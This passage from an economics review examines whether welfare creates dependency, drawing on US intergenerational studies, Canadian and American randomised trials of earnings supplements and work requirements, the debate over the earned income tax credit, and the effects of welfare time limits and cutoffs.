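States that pay more also differ in other ways, so Hartley and colleagues removed lasting differences between states and changes common to every state in a given year. This left the rises and falls in each state's benefit that departed from the national pattern. For example, a girl who was a teenager in the 1970s, when her state's benefit was high for that state, could be compared with a girl who was a teenager there in the 1980s, when it had fallen behind other states' benefits. They also accounted for the benefit, unemployment and poverty in the state where the daughter lived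 as an adult. If more mothers claimed when benefits were high, and their daughters later claimed more than other women facing the same rules, the extra claims could be an effect of growing up with welfare.

They also adjusted for daughters who received welfare themselves but hid it from interviewers. If only six in ten recipients report it, a measured gap of 15 percentage points implies a true gap of 25.

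| Effect of a mother's AFDC or TANF receipt on her daughter's chance of receipt in a given year, in percentage points | Before reform | After reform |
|---|---|---|
| AFDC or TANF, without the instrument | 14.5 | 4.5 |
| AFDC or TANF, with the instrument | 26.8 | 8.5 |
| AFDC or TANF, with the instrument and adjusted for hidden receipt | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| AFDC, TANF, food stamps or SSI, with the instrument | 29.9 | 33.9 |
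| AFDC, TANF, food stamps or SSI, with the instrument and adjusted for hidden receipt | 36.9 | 52.1 |

Before the reform, a mother's receipt of AFDC raised her daughter's chance of receiving it by more than 25 percentage points. The reform cut that effect by half to two-thirds. It did not reduce the effect on daughters' use of the wider safety net, which includes food stamps and SSI. The increases in the last two rows are too uncertain to count as real.

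### Does the American instrument work?

State benefit levels clearly influenced whether mothers claimed, which is the first requirement for a valid instrument. The second, that benefit levels affected daughters only through their mothers' claims, is harder to show. Hartley and colleagues used two versions of the instrument, the average and the highest benefit during the daughter's teenage years, and found no conflict between them in a standard statistical test. This is only mildly reassuring, because both versions come from the same state payments and any flaw in one is probably in the other.

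The assumption could fail because a higher benefit also gives more money to mothers who would have claimed anyway, and may keep them on welfare longer. The method understates the harm of growing up on welfare if the extra money helps their daughters, and overstates the effect of receiving welfare at all if the longer stays do damage.

The same method's estimates for other outcomes give further reason for doubt. They imply that a mother's receipt of benefits raised her daughter's chance of having a baby as a teenager by 72 percentage points, with a margin of error that extends past 100, and her chance of going no further than high school by 56 points. Effects this large are hard to believe, and they suggest that benefit levels reflect something else about the places and years in which these girls grew up.

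The estimates also apply mainly to mothers whose decision to claim depended on how much their state paid. As in Norway, these mothers may differ from the average recipient. Hartley and colleagues think this difference is the most likely reason their figures nearly double when they use the instrument.

### What the reform changed

The evidence that the reform weakened the link between mothers' and daughters' welfare use is stronger than the evidence on how much it did so. States changed their rules in different years, and in each case the link was fairly steady before the change and fell within the first few years after it. The link also fell in the simple comparison that doesn't use benefit levels.

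Hartley and colleagues argue that the programme's shrinking explains only part of the fall. When they measured the link relative to how common receipt was, it still fell by 44 percent. But when they also adjusted for hidden receipt, the fall was 32 percent and no longer statistically reliable.

Many daughters moved to other programmes. Among those whose mothers had received AFDC or TANF, the share who received only food stamps or SSI between the ages of 19 and 27 rose from 15 to 44 percent. The share who received any of these benefits rose from 59 to 77 percent. That share also rose from 19 to 32 percent among daughters whose mothers had received no cash welfare, so the growth of food stamps accounts for part of the change.

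The reform did not reliably weaken the links between a mother's welfare receipt and her daughter's low earnings, limited schooling or early motherhood. If growing up with cash welfare had held these daughters back, they should have done better once the link to it weakened. Poverty could explain why they did not, as could harm from welfare that persisted in some other form.

Like the Norwegian children, these daughters seem to have learned which programme is worth the effort, and the evidence fits well with their learning it from their mothers. Some mothers first claimed after their daughters had left home, usually because they still had younger children. These late claims raised the grown daughter's own chance of claiming by about 7 percentage points before the reform and lowered it by about 5.5 points afterwards. A woman who has struggled with TANF's work rules may well tell her daughter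 not to bother with it because food stamps are less trouble.

### How much of childhood a family spent on welfare

Hartley, Lamarche and Ziliak (2026) studied whether the length of exposure to welfare matters in *Childhood Welfare Exposure and Economic Outcomes for Adult Daughters and Sons*. They measured the share of childhood that sons and daughters spent on AFDC or TANF, and the share of their years between ages 19 and 27 in which they received TANF, AFDC, food stamps or SSI.

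The method compares children from before the reform with children from after it who rank the same in exposure to welfare. A child at the 87th percentile spent about 68 percent of childhood on welfare before the reform, but only about 40 percent after it. The 28-point difference serves as the estimate of how much the reform reduced time on welfare for a child at that rank.

Adults' use of benefits also changed for reasons other than the reform, such as the spread of food stamps. To measure that change, the researchers looked at children who spent less than about a quarter of childhood on welfare, a group whose exposure the reform hardly altered. They subtracted the change in this group from the change among children with more exposure, then divided the difference by the 28 points. The table shows the results for people who spent between 25 and 85 percent of childhood on welfare.

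| Place in the ranking by adult years on benefits | Daughters | Sons |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile (light users) | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| 25th percentile | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| Median | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| 75th percentile | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 90th percentile (heavy users) | −0.6 | −0.5 |

Each figure shows how many percentage points the share of early adult years spent on benefits changed for each extra percentage point of childhood spent on welfare. More welfare in childhood raised benefit use among people who used little as adults and lowered it among those who used most. The effects are statistically reliable at the 10th percentile of adult use for both sexes, and at the 90th for daughters only. The average effect for daughters was +0.25, not reliably different from zero.

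Light and heavy use here refer to use in adulthood. The figures compare positions in a ranking, which different people may hold before and after the reform, so they do not show that any particular heavy user would have claimed less after a longer childhood on welfare. Hartley and colleagues suggest that losing assistance in childhood may have harmed the most disadvantaged children, who then needed more help as adults. This is plausible, but the result could also come from an error in the estimated trend. The study compares adults in 1986 to 1992 with adults in 2008 to 2018, and food stamps grew enormously in between. If that growth reached people from the poorest homes more than others, subtracting the trend among children with little exposure would not fully account for it.

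Daughters also lost earnings. Each extra percentage point of childhood on welfare lowered their family's earnings by about 1.4 percent of the poverty line, and roughly two more years would lower them by about 14 percent of the poverty line. Daughters worked fewer hours but earned no less per hour. Caring for children may be part of the reason, since daughters were more likely than sons to live with children.

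The estimated average effect on sons' earnings was close to zero, but it is too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as the daughters'. It is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that growing up on welfare weakens the will to work in general, in which case sons would be expected to earn less too.

### When support in childhood helped

Other researchers have found that support in childhood makes people more self-sufficient later. Mothers' pensions, which American states began to pay in 1911, were the forerunner of AFDC. In *The long-run impact of cash transfers to poor families* (2016), Aizer, Eli, Ferrie and colleagues compared the sons of mothers who received the pensions with the sons of mothers who were rejected. The recipients' sons had about a third of a year more schooling, earned about 14 percent more as young adults and lived about a year longer. The rejected mothers tended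 to be slightly better off initially, so the comparison probably understates the benefit.

Food stamps spread across the United States county by county between 1961 and 1975, so researchers could compare children born in the same year in counties that started earlier or later. Bailey and colleagues did this with records on 17.5 million people in *Is the social safety net a long-term investment?* (2024). Children whose families received food stamps before they were five later scored 3 percent of a standard deviation higher on an index of economic self-sufficiency. This is a small gain, but they also lived about 1.2 years longer and were half a percentage point less likely to be in prison. Hoynes and colleagues (2016) had earlier found gains in self-sufficiency for women, the group for whom childhood on AFDC appears most harmful.

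Studies of the earned income tax credit, which tops up the wages of low-paid parents, have also found benefits for children. Bastian and Michelmore (2018) estimated that an extra $1,000 of credit while a child was 13 to 18 raised the chance of finishing college by 4.2 percent and later earnings by 2.2 percent. They attributed this mainly to parents earning more themselves. Barr and colleagues (2022) better isolated the effect of money by comparing children born just before and just after New Year, since only parents of December babies could claim child tax benefits for the year just ending. About $1,300 more in the first year of life raised earnings in young adulthood by at least 1 to 2 percent.

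These findings do not directly contradict the Norwegian and Dutch ones. Most researchers in this field measure whether children had access to a programme, as Hartley and colleagues point out, so their comparisons include families who never claimed. They also tend to study extra income in poor households, often when the children were very young. Toddlers can benefit from better food, but they are too young to learn that disability claims succeed, whereas the Norwegian children were already adults and could learn this.

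For teenagers, whether their parents work may matter more than how much support the family receives. The Dutch reform cut government payments and the tax credit raised them, but both led parents to earn more, and their teenage children did better. A benefit that parents can keep while working might therefore avoid some of the harm that critics attribute to welfare.

Mothers' pensions are the hardest program for those critics to explain, because they were cash welfare for poor mothers and the sons still did better. This result is also compatible with the 2026 study, which found no clear loss of earnings among sons. The historical study has no results for daughters, because women usually changed their names when they married and the researchers could not trace them.

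## Randomised trials of work requirements and earnings supplements

Randomised trials can help distinguish two explanations for why people stay on welfare. If living on welfare makes people dependent, a programme that moves them into work for a while should leave them less dependent after it ends. If they stay only because jobs pay little more, they should go back to welfare when the old terms return. Because a lottery decides who gets the programme, people who get it and people who don't start out alike on average, even in things that surveys seldom record.

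An effect that outlasts the programme would show that something changed while people were working, though not whether it was their skills, confidence or standing with employers. If the effect vanishes, the result is harder to interpret, because there may have been no trap, or a year or two of work may have been too little to repair the damage. The trials also can't measure any harm that welfare did before they began.

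### Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project

In the early 1990s the Canadian government paid for a trial of an unusually generous earnings supplement, a payment that welfare recipients get only while working. Researchers chose single parents in British Columbia and New Brunswick who had received welfare in at least 11 of the previous 12 months, and offered the supplement to a random half. Card and Hyslop (2005), in *Estimating the Effects of a Time-Limited Earnings Subsidy for Welfare-Leavers*, analysed the records of 5,617 of these parents. About 95 percent were women, and fewer than half had finished high school, but the parents had worked for more than seven years on average.

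To receive the supplement, a parent had to leave welfare and work at least 30 hours a week. The supplement equalled half the difference between her earnings and a benchmark, which was $2,500 a month in New Brunswick. She could draw it for three years, in any month when she worked full time, and could return to welfare in other months. But she had to find a full-time job and start drawing the supplement within twelve months of the offer, or she lost it permanently.

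Under the ordinary rules, welfare fell by a dollar for each dollar earned above a small allowance. In 1994, a New Brunswick mother with one child could get up to $712 a month in welfare. A full-time job at the minimum wage paid $867 a month, $155 more than welfare, or about $1 for each hour worked. The supplement added $817, raising her gain from working to $972 a month, or about $6.50 an hour before tax. Over three years, the supplement could total more than $29,000.

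About a third of the parents who received the offer qualified in time. The table shows the share of each group on welfare, including the parents who never qualified.

| Months after the lottery | Offered the supplement | Control group | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83.1% | 90.8% | −7.7 |
| 12 | 72.4% | 83.7% | −11.3 |
| 18 | 65.9% | 77.9% | −12.0 |
| 24 | 63.3% | 73.0% | −9.7 |
| 36 | 58.8% | 65.4% | −6.6 |
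| 48 | 53.5% | 56.7% | −3.2 |
| 60 | 48.4% | 50.6% | −2.2 |
| 69 | 45.0% | 45.0% | 0.0 |

The difference in welfare receipt peaked at 14 percentage points in month 15, one of the largest effects any experiment had recorded. It had disappeared by month 69, about a year and a half after the last payment.

A study without a control group could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the supplement had a lasting effect on welfare receipt. In month 69, 25 percent of the parents who had qualified for the supplement were on welfare, compared with 55 percent of those who were offered it but did not qualify. This difference was due to selection. The parents who qualified were better educated and nearly three times as likely to have had a job when the trial began, so many of them would have left welfare anyway.

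The effect faded mainly because the control group caught up. Employment among parents offered the supplement reached about 40 percent after a year and then changed little, while employment in the control group kept rising until it matched. Everyone in the control group had been a long-term recipient, yet more than half were off welfare in month 69. This is hard to reconcile with a trap that holds most people who fall into it. A trap could still hold a minority, since 22 percent of the control group received welfare in all 69 months. The supplement cut that share to 17 percent among parents offered it.

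### An incentive to qualify and an incentive to keep working

The twelve-month deadline gave parents two separate reasons to take a job. A job brought in the supplement that month, and it also secured the right to the supplement for the next three years. Card and Hyslop separate the two with a simple model of the lowest wage a woman will accept. Without the supplement, she takes a full-time job only if it pays at least

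b + c

where b is her welfare benefit and c is what working costs her, including childcare and lost free time. Once she has qualified, the lowest wage she will accept is the w for which

w + s(w) = b + c

where s(w) is the supplement on a wage of w.

If the New Brunswick mother who receives $712 a month in welfare would need another $1,000 a month to make working worthwhile, she needs a job that pays $1,712 without the supplement. With it, she needs a job that pays only $924, because the supplement adds $788. The minimum-wage job pays $867 and brings a supplement of $817, which leaves her $28 short. But if she hasn't qualified yet and the deadline is near, she may take that job anyway, because it preserves her right to a supplement on any better job she finds later. She may well quit after qualifying. When her three years of eligibility run out, she again needs a job that pays $1,712.

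The records fit this account fairly well. Many parents who qualified just before the deadline were back on welfare within a few months. Among all those who qualified, welfare receipt rose by about 4 percentage points when the payments ended.

Card and Hyslop estimated the effect of each incentive with a statistical model that allows for state dependence and for lasting differences between people. Among parents who qualified, the incentive to qualify accounted for about 55 percent of the peak effect, but 15 percent or less by the end of the third year, when the incentive to keep working explained nearly all of the remaining effect. A permanent supplement with no deadline would therefore probably have had a much smaller peak effect. The effect of the incentive to qualify took a couple of years to wear off because a person who is off welfare one month tends to be off it the next, as the panel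 studies also found.

### What remained after three years of payments

Supporters of such programmes hoped that people would learn skills in their first jobs and move on to better ones. In Canada, between 60 and 80 percent of the extra jobs paid within a dollar of the minimum hourly wage. After 52 months, parents offered the supplement earned no higher wages than those in the control group.

This is weaker evidence against the skills theory than it sounds, because the parents offered the supplement had worked an average of only 0.28 years more than the control group, on top of the seven years they already had. Card and Hyslop calculate that this much experience would normally raise pay by only 1 or 2 percent. Using the lottery, they also estimate that a full extra year of work lowered wages by about 3 percent. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 12 percent to a rise of about 6 percent,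 so an ordinary return to experience is still possible. The trial does count against the more hopeful idea that a short time in a low-paid job transforms a person's prospects.

Card and Hyslop also considered whether working had become a habit, which would keep some parents off welfare even though their wages had not improved. They thought the evidence was against this, because employment in the two groups was equal within months of the last payments. They also tried a version of their model in which part of the supplement's effect could outlast it, and estimated that part at 43 percent. For parents who had qualified for the supplement, this version fitted the data better in months 55 to 64 but worse in months 65 to 69, when it missed a rise in their welfare receipt, so they set it aside. Their conclusion about habit seems right for the long run, though some of the effect may have lingered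 for a year or so.

MDRC, a research organisation that runs trials of social programmes, found in its *Final Report on the Self-Sufficiency Project for Long-Term Welfare Recipients* that the earnings supplement improved primary-school children's performance at school. This gain persisted after the payments stopped, unlike the economic effects on their parents.

### The trial with new applicants

A companion trial in British Columbia offered the same supplement to single parents who had just gone on welfare, but only if they stayed on it for a year. They then had another year to find full-time work and claim the supplement. Card and Hyslop (2006), in *Understanding the Dynamic Effects of the Self-Sufficiency Project Applicant Study*, followed 3,283 of these parents for seven years.

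The government wanted to know whether the offer would encourage people to stay on welfare longer. It did so slightly, as 57 percent of those who received it stayed for the full year, compared with 54 percent of the control group. Most of the people who delayed leaving seem to have already had full-time jobs and to have stayed on welfare while working to remain eligible for the offer.

Once the supplement became available, welfare receipt in the group offered it fell below that in the control group. The difference peaked at 11 percentage points in month 27, when 34 percent of the offer group and 45 percent of the control group were on welfare. Only 57 percent of the offer group could become eligible for the supplement, so the response was larger than the 11-point difference suggests. The difference was 3 points in month 60, when the last payments had ended, and close to zero by month 84.

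Unlike some of the long-term recipients, the applicants who had drawn the supplement did not rush back to welfare when it ran out. In Card and Hyslop's model, between 60 and 90 percent of the effect of the incentive to keep working remained after the payments ended. It then shrank by about 3 percent a month, so half of it was gone after two years. A model in which the effect stopped with the payments fitted the data much worse.

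These figures are less certain than the basic comparison between the two groups. Within the margin of error, the effect could have faded by anywhere from about zero to nearly 6 percent a month, so it could have halved in a year or hardly faded at all. The model also predicts a larger overall difference after the third year than the records show. Card and Hyslop attribute this discrepancy to the people who left welfare too early to be eligible. Among them, those who had received the offer were later on welfare about 2 percentage points more often than those in the control group, possibly by chance.

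### Why the effect lasted longer for applicants

Card and Hyslop describe the lasting effect among applicants as habit persistence, mainly because wages had not risen. The applicants had spent only about 4 of the previous 36 months on welfare, compared with 30 for the long-term recipients. One could speculate that the habit of working is easier to recover before time on welfare has weakened it.

But the two groups differed in other ways. The applicants had worked for about ten years on average, and 62 percent had finished high school, compared with 45 percent of the long-term recipients. The extra jobs the applicants took paid about as much as other applicants' jobs, while most of those the long-term recipients took paid close to the minimum wage.

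Better-paid jobs are easier to keep when a supplement ends. In Card and Hyslop's simple model this can't explain the result, because anyone who would keep such a job without the supplement would also have accepted it without one. But the model assumes that job offers arrive at a fixed rate however hard a person looks. If the supplement led applicants to search harder, some may have found decent jobs a year or two earlier. They would then have stayed in those jobs after the payments ended, and the effect would have faded as the control group found similar ones. In the welfare records this would look just like a habit, even though nobody's attitude to work had changed.

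Changes to the welfare rules are another possible explanation. In 1996 British Columbia began paying $103 a month per child to all low-income families and cut welfare benefits by the same amount, so parents no longer lost that money by working. It also barred people who quit a job without good reason from welfare for six months. Both changes gave parents a reason to stay in work after their supplement ended. They can't be the whole explanation, since more than half of the long-term recipients also lived in British Columbia, where the effect on their employment had disappeared by month 52.

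### Work requirements in eleven American programmes

The largest American trial, the National Evaluation of Welfare-to-Work Strategies, tested obligations rather than earnings supplements. It covered eleven programmes in seven places and followed more than 40,000 single parents for five years each, between 1991 and 1999. People in the programmes had to look for work or attend classes, and could lose part of their benefit if they refused. In Atlanta, Grand Rapids and Riverside, the trial randomly assigned people to a programme that pushed them to find a job quickly, one that put basic education first, or a control group with no obligations.

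Most recipients worked at some point even without a programme. Over the five years, between 66 percent (Riverside) and 88 percent (Grand Rapids) of the control group did so. The programmes mainly got people into work sooner or for longer. In the three cities with both kinds of programme, pushing people to find jobs quickly raised total five-year earnings by about $1,500 to $2,500. By the end of year five, most of the eleven programmes no longer had a reliable effect on employment or earnings. In a few places, some of the control group had begun to receive similar services by then, which makes the late effects look somewhat smaller than they were.

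The effects on welfare lasted longer. Over the five years, people in the programmes spent two to six fewer months on welfare than the control group, and most programmes were still reducing welfare spending at the end. Some people who had left welfare for a job evidently lost the job but did not return to welfare, even though they may still have qualified. The 1996 reform, which made welfare less welcoming everywhere, may have deterred them. Programme members had about the same income as the control group because lower benefits cancelled out their higher earnings. They were less dependent on welfare by the usual measure, but by the fifth year they were mostly no more likely than the control group to be supporting themselves by working.

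The education-first programmes started slowly and never overtook the quick-job programmes, although they should have if a lack of skills had been the main obstacle. In the three cities they cost 40 to 90 percent more and did not lead to better jobs or faster growth in earnings. People without a high-school diploma, whom classes should have helped most, earned less over the five years in the education-first programmes than in the quick-job ones. But fewer than a quarter of those people had gained a diploma or its equivalent by the end, so the programmes were a poor test of whether better skills raise earnings.

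The programme in Portland, Oregon did much better than the rest. Its staff used both job search and short courses, and encouraged people to hold out for jobs paying well above the minimum wage. Participants spent 21 percent more time in work than the control group and earned about $5,000 more over five years. The strong local economy may have helped, though programmes in other places with plenty of jobs did not do as well.

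### Minnesota's supplement, with and without an obligation

Minnesota began a trial of its Family Investment Program in 1994, with about 9,200 single parents. Under the old rules, a mother who had worked for more than four months could earn $120 a month before losing a dollar of benefit for each extra dollar she earned. The new rules let a mother of two earn about $250 a month before losing any benefit, and she then lost 62 cents for each extra dollar. The program also required parents who had been on welfare for two of the previous three years to work or take part in activities meant to prepare them for work.

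In urban counties, a third group received the better financial terms without the obligation. Michalopoulos (2005) found in *Does Making Work Pay Still Pay?* that most of the increase in employment among long-term recipients came from the obligation. The better terms were the main reason families' incomes rose, but on their own they slightly reduced average earnings because some parents used the extra money to work fewer hours.

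The programme also increased welfare receipt, because families had to stay on welfare to get the supplement, whereas in Canada they had to leave welfare to get it. A supplement can therefore make people look more or less dependent depending on whether it is paid through welfare or separately, even if its effect on work is the same.

For long-term recipients, the full programme raised employment by 13 or 14 percentage points by the end of the first year, but by only about 1 point in the last quarter of the follow-up. In June 1998, the state had moved the programme and control groups on to the same new rules. To separate the effect of this change, Michalopoulos compared parents who had joined the trial in spring 1994 with those who had joined in early 1995 and so had spent less time in it when the rules changed. The gain in income collapsed for both sets of parents when the rules changed, but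 the gain in employment faded in much the same way however long they had been in the trial by then. Michalopoulos cautiously infers that a longer-lasting supplement would have kept incomes up but would not have kept employment higher than in the control group.

### How an average can hide opposite responses

Connecticut's Jobs First programme combined a very generous supplement with a short time limit. The trial began in 1996 and covered about 4,800 recipients and applicants in New Haven and Manchester. They had to look for work or attend basic education, and could normally receive welfare for only 21 months. Until then, a working parent kept her whole welfare and food-stamp payment, $764 a month for a mother of two, as long as she earned less than the poverty line of $1,111, but lost all of it if she earned more.

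These rules encouraged some women to work more and others to work less. A woman who would otherwise have had no job becomes more self-reliant if she takes one paying $600 a month, and her income before tax rises from $764 to $1,364. A woman who would otherwise have left welfare for a job paying $1,250 a month can instead stay on welfare, work fewer hours for $1,100, and have a total of $1,864.

If 10 women in every 100 respond like the first and 40 like the second, average earnings don't change, although half the women have changed what they do. A researcher who looked only at average earnings would conclude that incentives don't matter.

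Something like this seems to have happened in Connecticut. Michalopoulos reports that Jobs First raised earnings proportionately less than employment. He also cites a 2003 analysis by Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes, which indicated that the programme discouraged people from earning at the top of the range. The drop at the poverty line was probably less abrupt in practice, since the welfare office learned of higher earnings only when a family renewed its claim.

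Jobs First raised employment by between 4 and 7 percentage points from the second quarter onwards, and unlike in the other programmes, the effect did not clearly fade over about four years. The early months of work may have had a lasting effect, or families who had reached the 21-month time limit may have had less choice about working. The trial cannot separate these explanations because everyone in the programme was subject to both the earnings supplement and the time limit. Welfare receipt rose at first, then fell below the control group's once families began to reach the limit. Much of the income gain disappeared at the same time.

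### Incentives, skills and habit

The trials give the most support to the theory that people stay on welfare because work doesn't pay. Some Canadian parents who had spent most of three years on welfare started work within months of being offered an earnings supplement, which would be surprising if those years had destroyed their willingness to work. But about two-thirds of those offered the supplement never took it up, even though it would have roughly doubled their earnings in a minimum-wage job.

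Some of these parents evidently could work but needed more than money. In New Brunswick, about 300 long-term recipients were offered the supplement together with voluntary help in finding and keeping a job. Michalopoulos reports that half of them took up the supplement, compared with 35 percent of those who received only the financial offer. This is consistent with learned helplessness, since discouraged people may miss a new opportunity until somebody helps them towards it, but it is equally consistent with recipients not knowing anyone who could tell them about a job.

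If welfare wears people down over time, the programmes' effects should be smallest for people who have been on welfare longest and worked least. Michalopoulos looked separately at the most disadvantaged people in each trial, those with at least two years on welfare, no high-school qualification and no work in the previous year.

| Effect on employment, in percentage points | Peak, all | Last quarter, all | Last quarter, most disadvantaged |
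|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project | 14 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Minnesota's Family Investment Program | 13 to 14 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Connecticut's Jobs First | about 7 | 6.6 | 14.0 |

For Canada and Minnesota, the first two columns cover only long-term recipients, and the last column also includes newer applicants. The Canadian figure of 3.8 is only weakly reliable.

The programmes had more lasting effects on the people who seemed most likely to stay on welfare, although these gains also shrank over time in Canada and Minnesota. These people had evidently not lost the ability to respond, but work did not necessarily change them more than it changed others. Similar people in the control groups were less likely to find jobs on their own, so fewer of them caught up. Poor schooling and little work experience, rather than time spent on welfare, could also explain why they were less likely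 to find jobs.

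## What happened when benefits were cut or time-limited

Between the early 1990s and 1999, the share of American families headed by a woman that received welfare fell from 33 to 15 percent. Employment among these women rose by 14 percentage points from 1993 to 1999. Their average annual earnings rose by about $4,260, and average family income rose by nearly as much, even though many had lost their benefits.

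The caseload falls whenever a woman leaves welfare, whether she then supports herself, lives on a partner's income or another programme, or becomes destitute. These figures alone therefore don't prove that withdrawing support restores self-reliance, although supporters of the 1996 reform see them as proof.

### Dividing the credit for the 1990s

Unemployment was also falling in these years, and in 1993 Congress expanded the earned income tax credit for low-paid parents, raising the maximum for a family with two or more children from $1,511 to $3,556 a year. If the credit drew mothers into work, the 1990s are evidence for topping up wages rather than for taking support away.

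The economist Jeffrey Grogger estimated how much each change contributed between 1993 and 1999.

| Cause | Share of the fall in welfare use | Share of the rise in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Time limits | 12% | 7% |
| Other welfare reforms | 2% | 6% |
| Larger tax credit | 16% | 34% |
| Falling unemployment | 10% | 21% |

NBER's *Effects of Welfare Time Limits* (2001), a summary of this work, calls the tax credit particularly important. But more than half of the fall in welfare use remained unexplained. Grogger counted a state as having reformed only once it had formally changed its rules, so the estimates would miss any effect of welfare offices discouraging applicants before then.

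Most studies of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) compare single mothers of two or more children, who gained most from the 1993 expansion, with mothers of one child or childless women. They assume that nothing else affected the larger families more. Kleven (2019) examined every federal and state expansion since the credit began in 1975 and challenged that assumption in *The EITC and the Extensive Margin*. With the 1993 expansion excluded, about 500 estimates of the effect on employment centred on zero.

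After 1993, employment rose by about 10 percentage points more for single mothers of one child than for childless single women. The difference was 15 points for mothers of two, 20 for mothers of three and almost 30 for mothers of four or more. The expanded Earned Income Tax Credit cannot easily explain this pattern, since it was the same for a mother of two as for a mother of four. Welfare reform can explain it because women with more children had been more likely to receive welfare. Kleven attributes most of the rise in employment to the welfare reforms and the strong economy.

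Schanzenbach and Strain (2020), in *Employment Effects of the Earned Income Tax Credit*, disagree with Kleven. By their estimates, four of the five federal expansions of the credit raised employment among less educated single mothers, and the 1993 expansion did so even in states that had not yet reformed welfare. By 1996, employment among less educated mothers of two had risen 11 percentage points relative to similar childless women, and they attribute 83 percent of that rise to the credit. In their view, Kleven found little effect partly because the analysis included well-educated women, who mostly earn too much to qualify, and did not allow booms and recessions to affect mothers differently from childless women. They add that one of Kleven's controls for welfare reform absorbs much of the credit's effect.

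The result for states without reforms is their best evidence, but newer work weakens it. Looney (2026), in *Welfare Reform and the Earned Income Tax Credit in the 1990s*, used women's age, schooling and other characteristics to predict how likely each was to be on welfare and out of work before the reforms. About 13 percent of single mothers with one child had been on welfare and out of work, compared with 26 percent of those with more children. Across all single women, employment rose by 6.5 percentage points more for each additional 10 points of predicted likelihood. On that basis, employment should have risen by about 8 points for mothers with one child and 17 for those with more, and it actually rose by 7 and 17.

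When Looney adjusted four leading studies for this likelihood, the estimated effect of the credit fell to zero in all four. The relationship was also almost the same in states that reformed early and states that did not, so pressure on recipients may have spread before the formal rules changed.

The adjustment could remove some of the credit's real effect, since the credit should also help women who are out of work the most. Looney's best reply is that among mothers who had been equally likely to be on welfare, employment trends were nearly the same for those with one child and those with several, although the credit grew much more for the larger families. That is hard to reconcile with a large effect of the credit. It is weaker evidence that the reform caused all of the rise in employment, because a boom should also help women who had been out of work the most. The credit probably mattered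 much less than the early studies concluded, but it is still unclear how much of the remaining rise came from the reform and how much from the economy.

### Saving up months of welfare

Time limits can change what people do long before anyone reaches them. A mother can receive TANF only until her youngest child turns 18. If that child is three, the federal limit gives her five years of benefits to spread over 15 years, so she may want to save some in case she later loses a job. If her youngest is 13 or older, she will stop qualifying before she can exceed the limit, so it should make no difference to her.

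Grogger found that time limits reduced welfare use by 6.6 percentage points among families whose youngest child was three, relative to families whose youngest was 13 or older, and raised employment by 3.4 points. The results barely changed after excluding every state and year in which anyone could already have reached the limit, so mothers were evidently saving their months of eligibility. Grogger (2004), in *Time Limits and Welfare Use*, estimated that this anticipation explained 12 to 13 percent of the fall in welfare use in the late 1990s. Grogger and Michalopoulos (2003), in *Welfare Dynamics under Time Limits*, tested the same idea with data from a randomised trial in Florida.

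Someone who gives up a benefit today because she may need it more in six years is planning carefully. This doesn't fit the view that recipients have lost the ability to manage their own lives, though the most discouraged recipients may not have been among those who saved their benefits for later.

Time limits reduced welfare use about twice as much as they raised employment, and they had no reliable effect on earnings or income, so leaving welfare early did not necessarily mean becoming self-supporting. Grogger suspected that many of the women who left had already been working while on welfare and simply gave up the benefits. Stricter limits in the 2010s had even less effect on work. Pepin (2020), in *The Effects of Welfare Time Limits on Access to Financial Resources*, found that they cut yearly participation in TANF by 22 percent but generally did not raise single mothers' employment or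 earnings in states whose programmes were already less generous.

### Did the 1996 reform succeed?

The best argument for the reform is that single mothers went to work and kept working. In the late 1960s, and again in the early 1990s, their labour force participation was about 14 percentage points below that of childless single women. In Kleven's figures, the gap closed in about five years and did not reopen over the next two decades. In the randomised trials, by contrast, most employment effects faded as the control groups caught up. AEI's *The Debt Ceiling Deal Refocuses TANF on Employment and Self-Sufficiency* (2023), a commentary from a think tank that favours work requirements, compares the five years before the reform with the five years after and reports that the share of never-married mothers in work rose from 46.4 to 62.6 percent. If the reform caused much of this, many women whom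 critics called dependent could support themselves at least partly, and did so once the rules changed.

AEI also says that child poverty fell by more than 60 percent, but this is weaker evidence of self-reliance because AEI does not separate the reform's effect from that of growing tax credits and food assistance. The tax credit now has almost 30 times as many recipients as cash welfare, so many mothers who left welfare for work still rely on public money. Their daughters also often moved to food stamps rather than leaving benefits altogether.

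The best argument against the reform concerns the poorest women. *Literature review on the impact of welfare policy design on children* (Broadway, LoRiggio and colleagues, 2021) reports that incomes fell among poorer and less educated American families during the reform period, even as average incomes rose. Researchers call single mothers with neither a job nor cash welfare "disconnected".

Researchers disagree about how poor these families became. Kathryn Edin and Luke Shaefer argued in *$2.00 a Day* (2015) that about 1.5 million households with children had less than $2 in cash per person per day in 2011, more than twice as many as in 1996. *The Use and Misuse of Income Data and Extreme Poverty in the United States* (2021), by Bruce Meyer and colleagues, checked survey answers against tax and benefit records. More than 90 percent of the households that seemed to be below the $2 line were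 above it, and most of these had been misclassified because they misreported their income. Nearly all the rest were people living alone. The reform is therefore unlikely to have left many families with almost nothing. The findings don't rule out serious losses, since a mother whose income falls from $12,000 to $6,000 a year is still well above the $2 line.

### Michigan's sudden cut-off

In autumn 2011 Michigan began counting past years on TANF towards a stricter time limit, and more than 10,000 families lost their benefits from one month to the next. *Cutoff from Support* (Al-Chanati and Husted, 2021) used state records to compare such families with others that stayed on the programme. A typical mother of two with no earnings had been getting about $500 a month in cash and slightly more in food assistance, so losing the cash cut her income by about half.

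Losing welfare raised single mothers' employment by about 4 percentage points, from a base of 25 percent. Their average earnings rose by about $500 a year as a result, but the lost benefit had been worth about $6,000. About 60 percent of the families had no formal earnings afterwards. Among those who worked, even gains near the top of the range were smaller than the lost benefit.

State records miss cash jobs and help from relatives, so some families were better off than these figures suggest. But unrecorded work would have to be very common to change the conclusion that a small minority of the families became more self-reliant and most became poorer.

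The same reform left the remaining families with different numbers of months of benefits, depending on how many they had already used. About 10 percent left welfare in response even though their limits were far off, which supports Grogger's finding that people save their eligibility for later. Families who knew their benefits were about to end earned more three years later than families who lost them without warning. Al-Chanati and Husted treat the earnings comparison as only suggestive because the two groups may have differed in other ways.

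### Young people who lost disability benefits at 18

SSI supports disabled children in poor families as well as poor adults. The 1996 act required children on SSI whose 18th birthday fell after 22 August 1996 to pass a medical review at 18 under the stricter adult rules. Officials let nearly everyone who had turned 18 earlier move to the adult programme without a review. *Does Welfare Inhibit Success?* (Deshpande 2016) compared young people who turned 18 on either side of that date.

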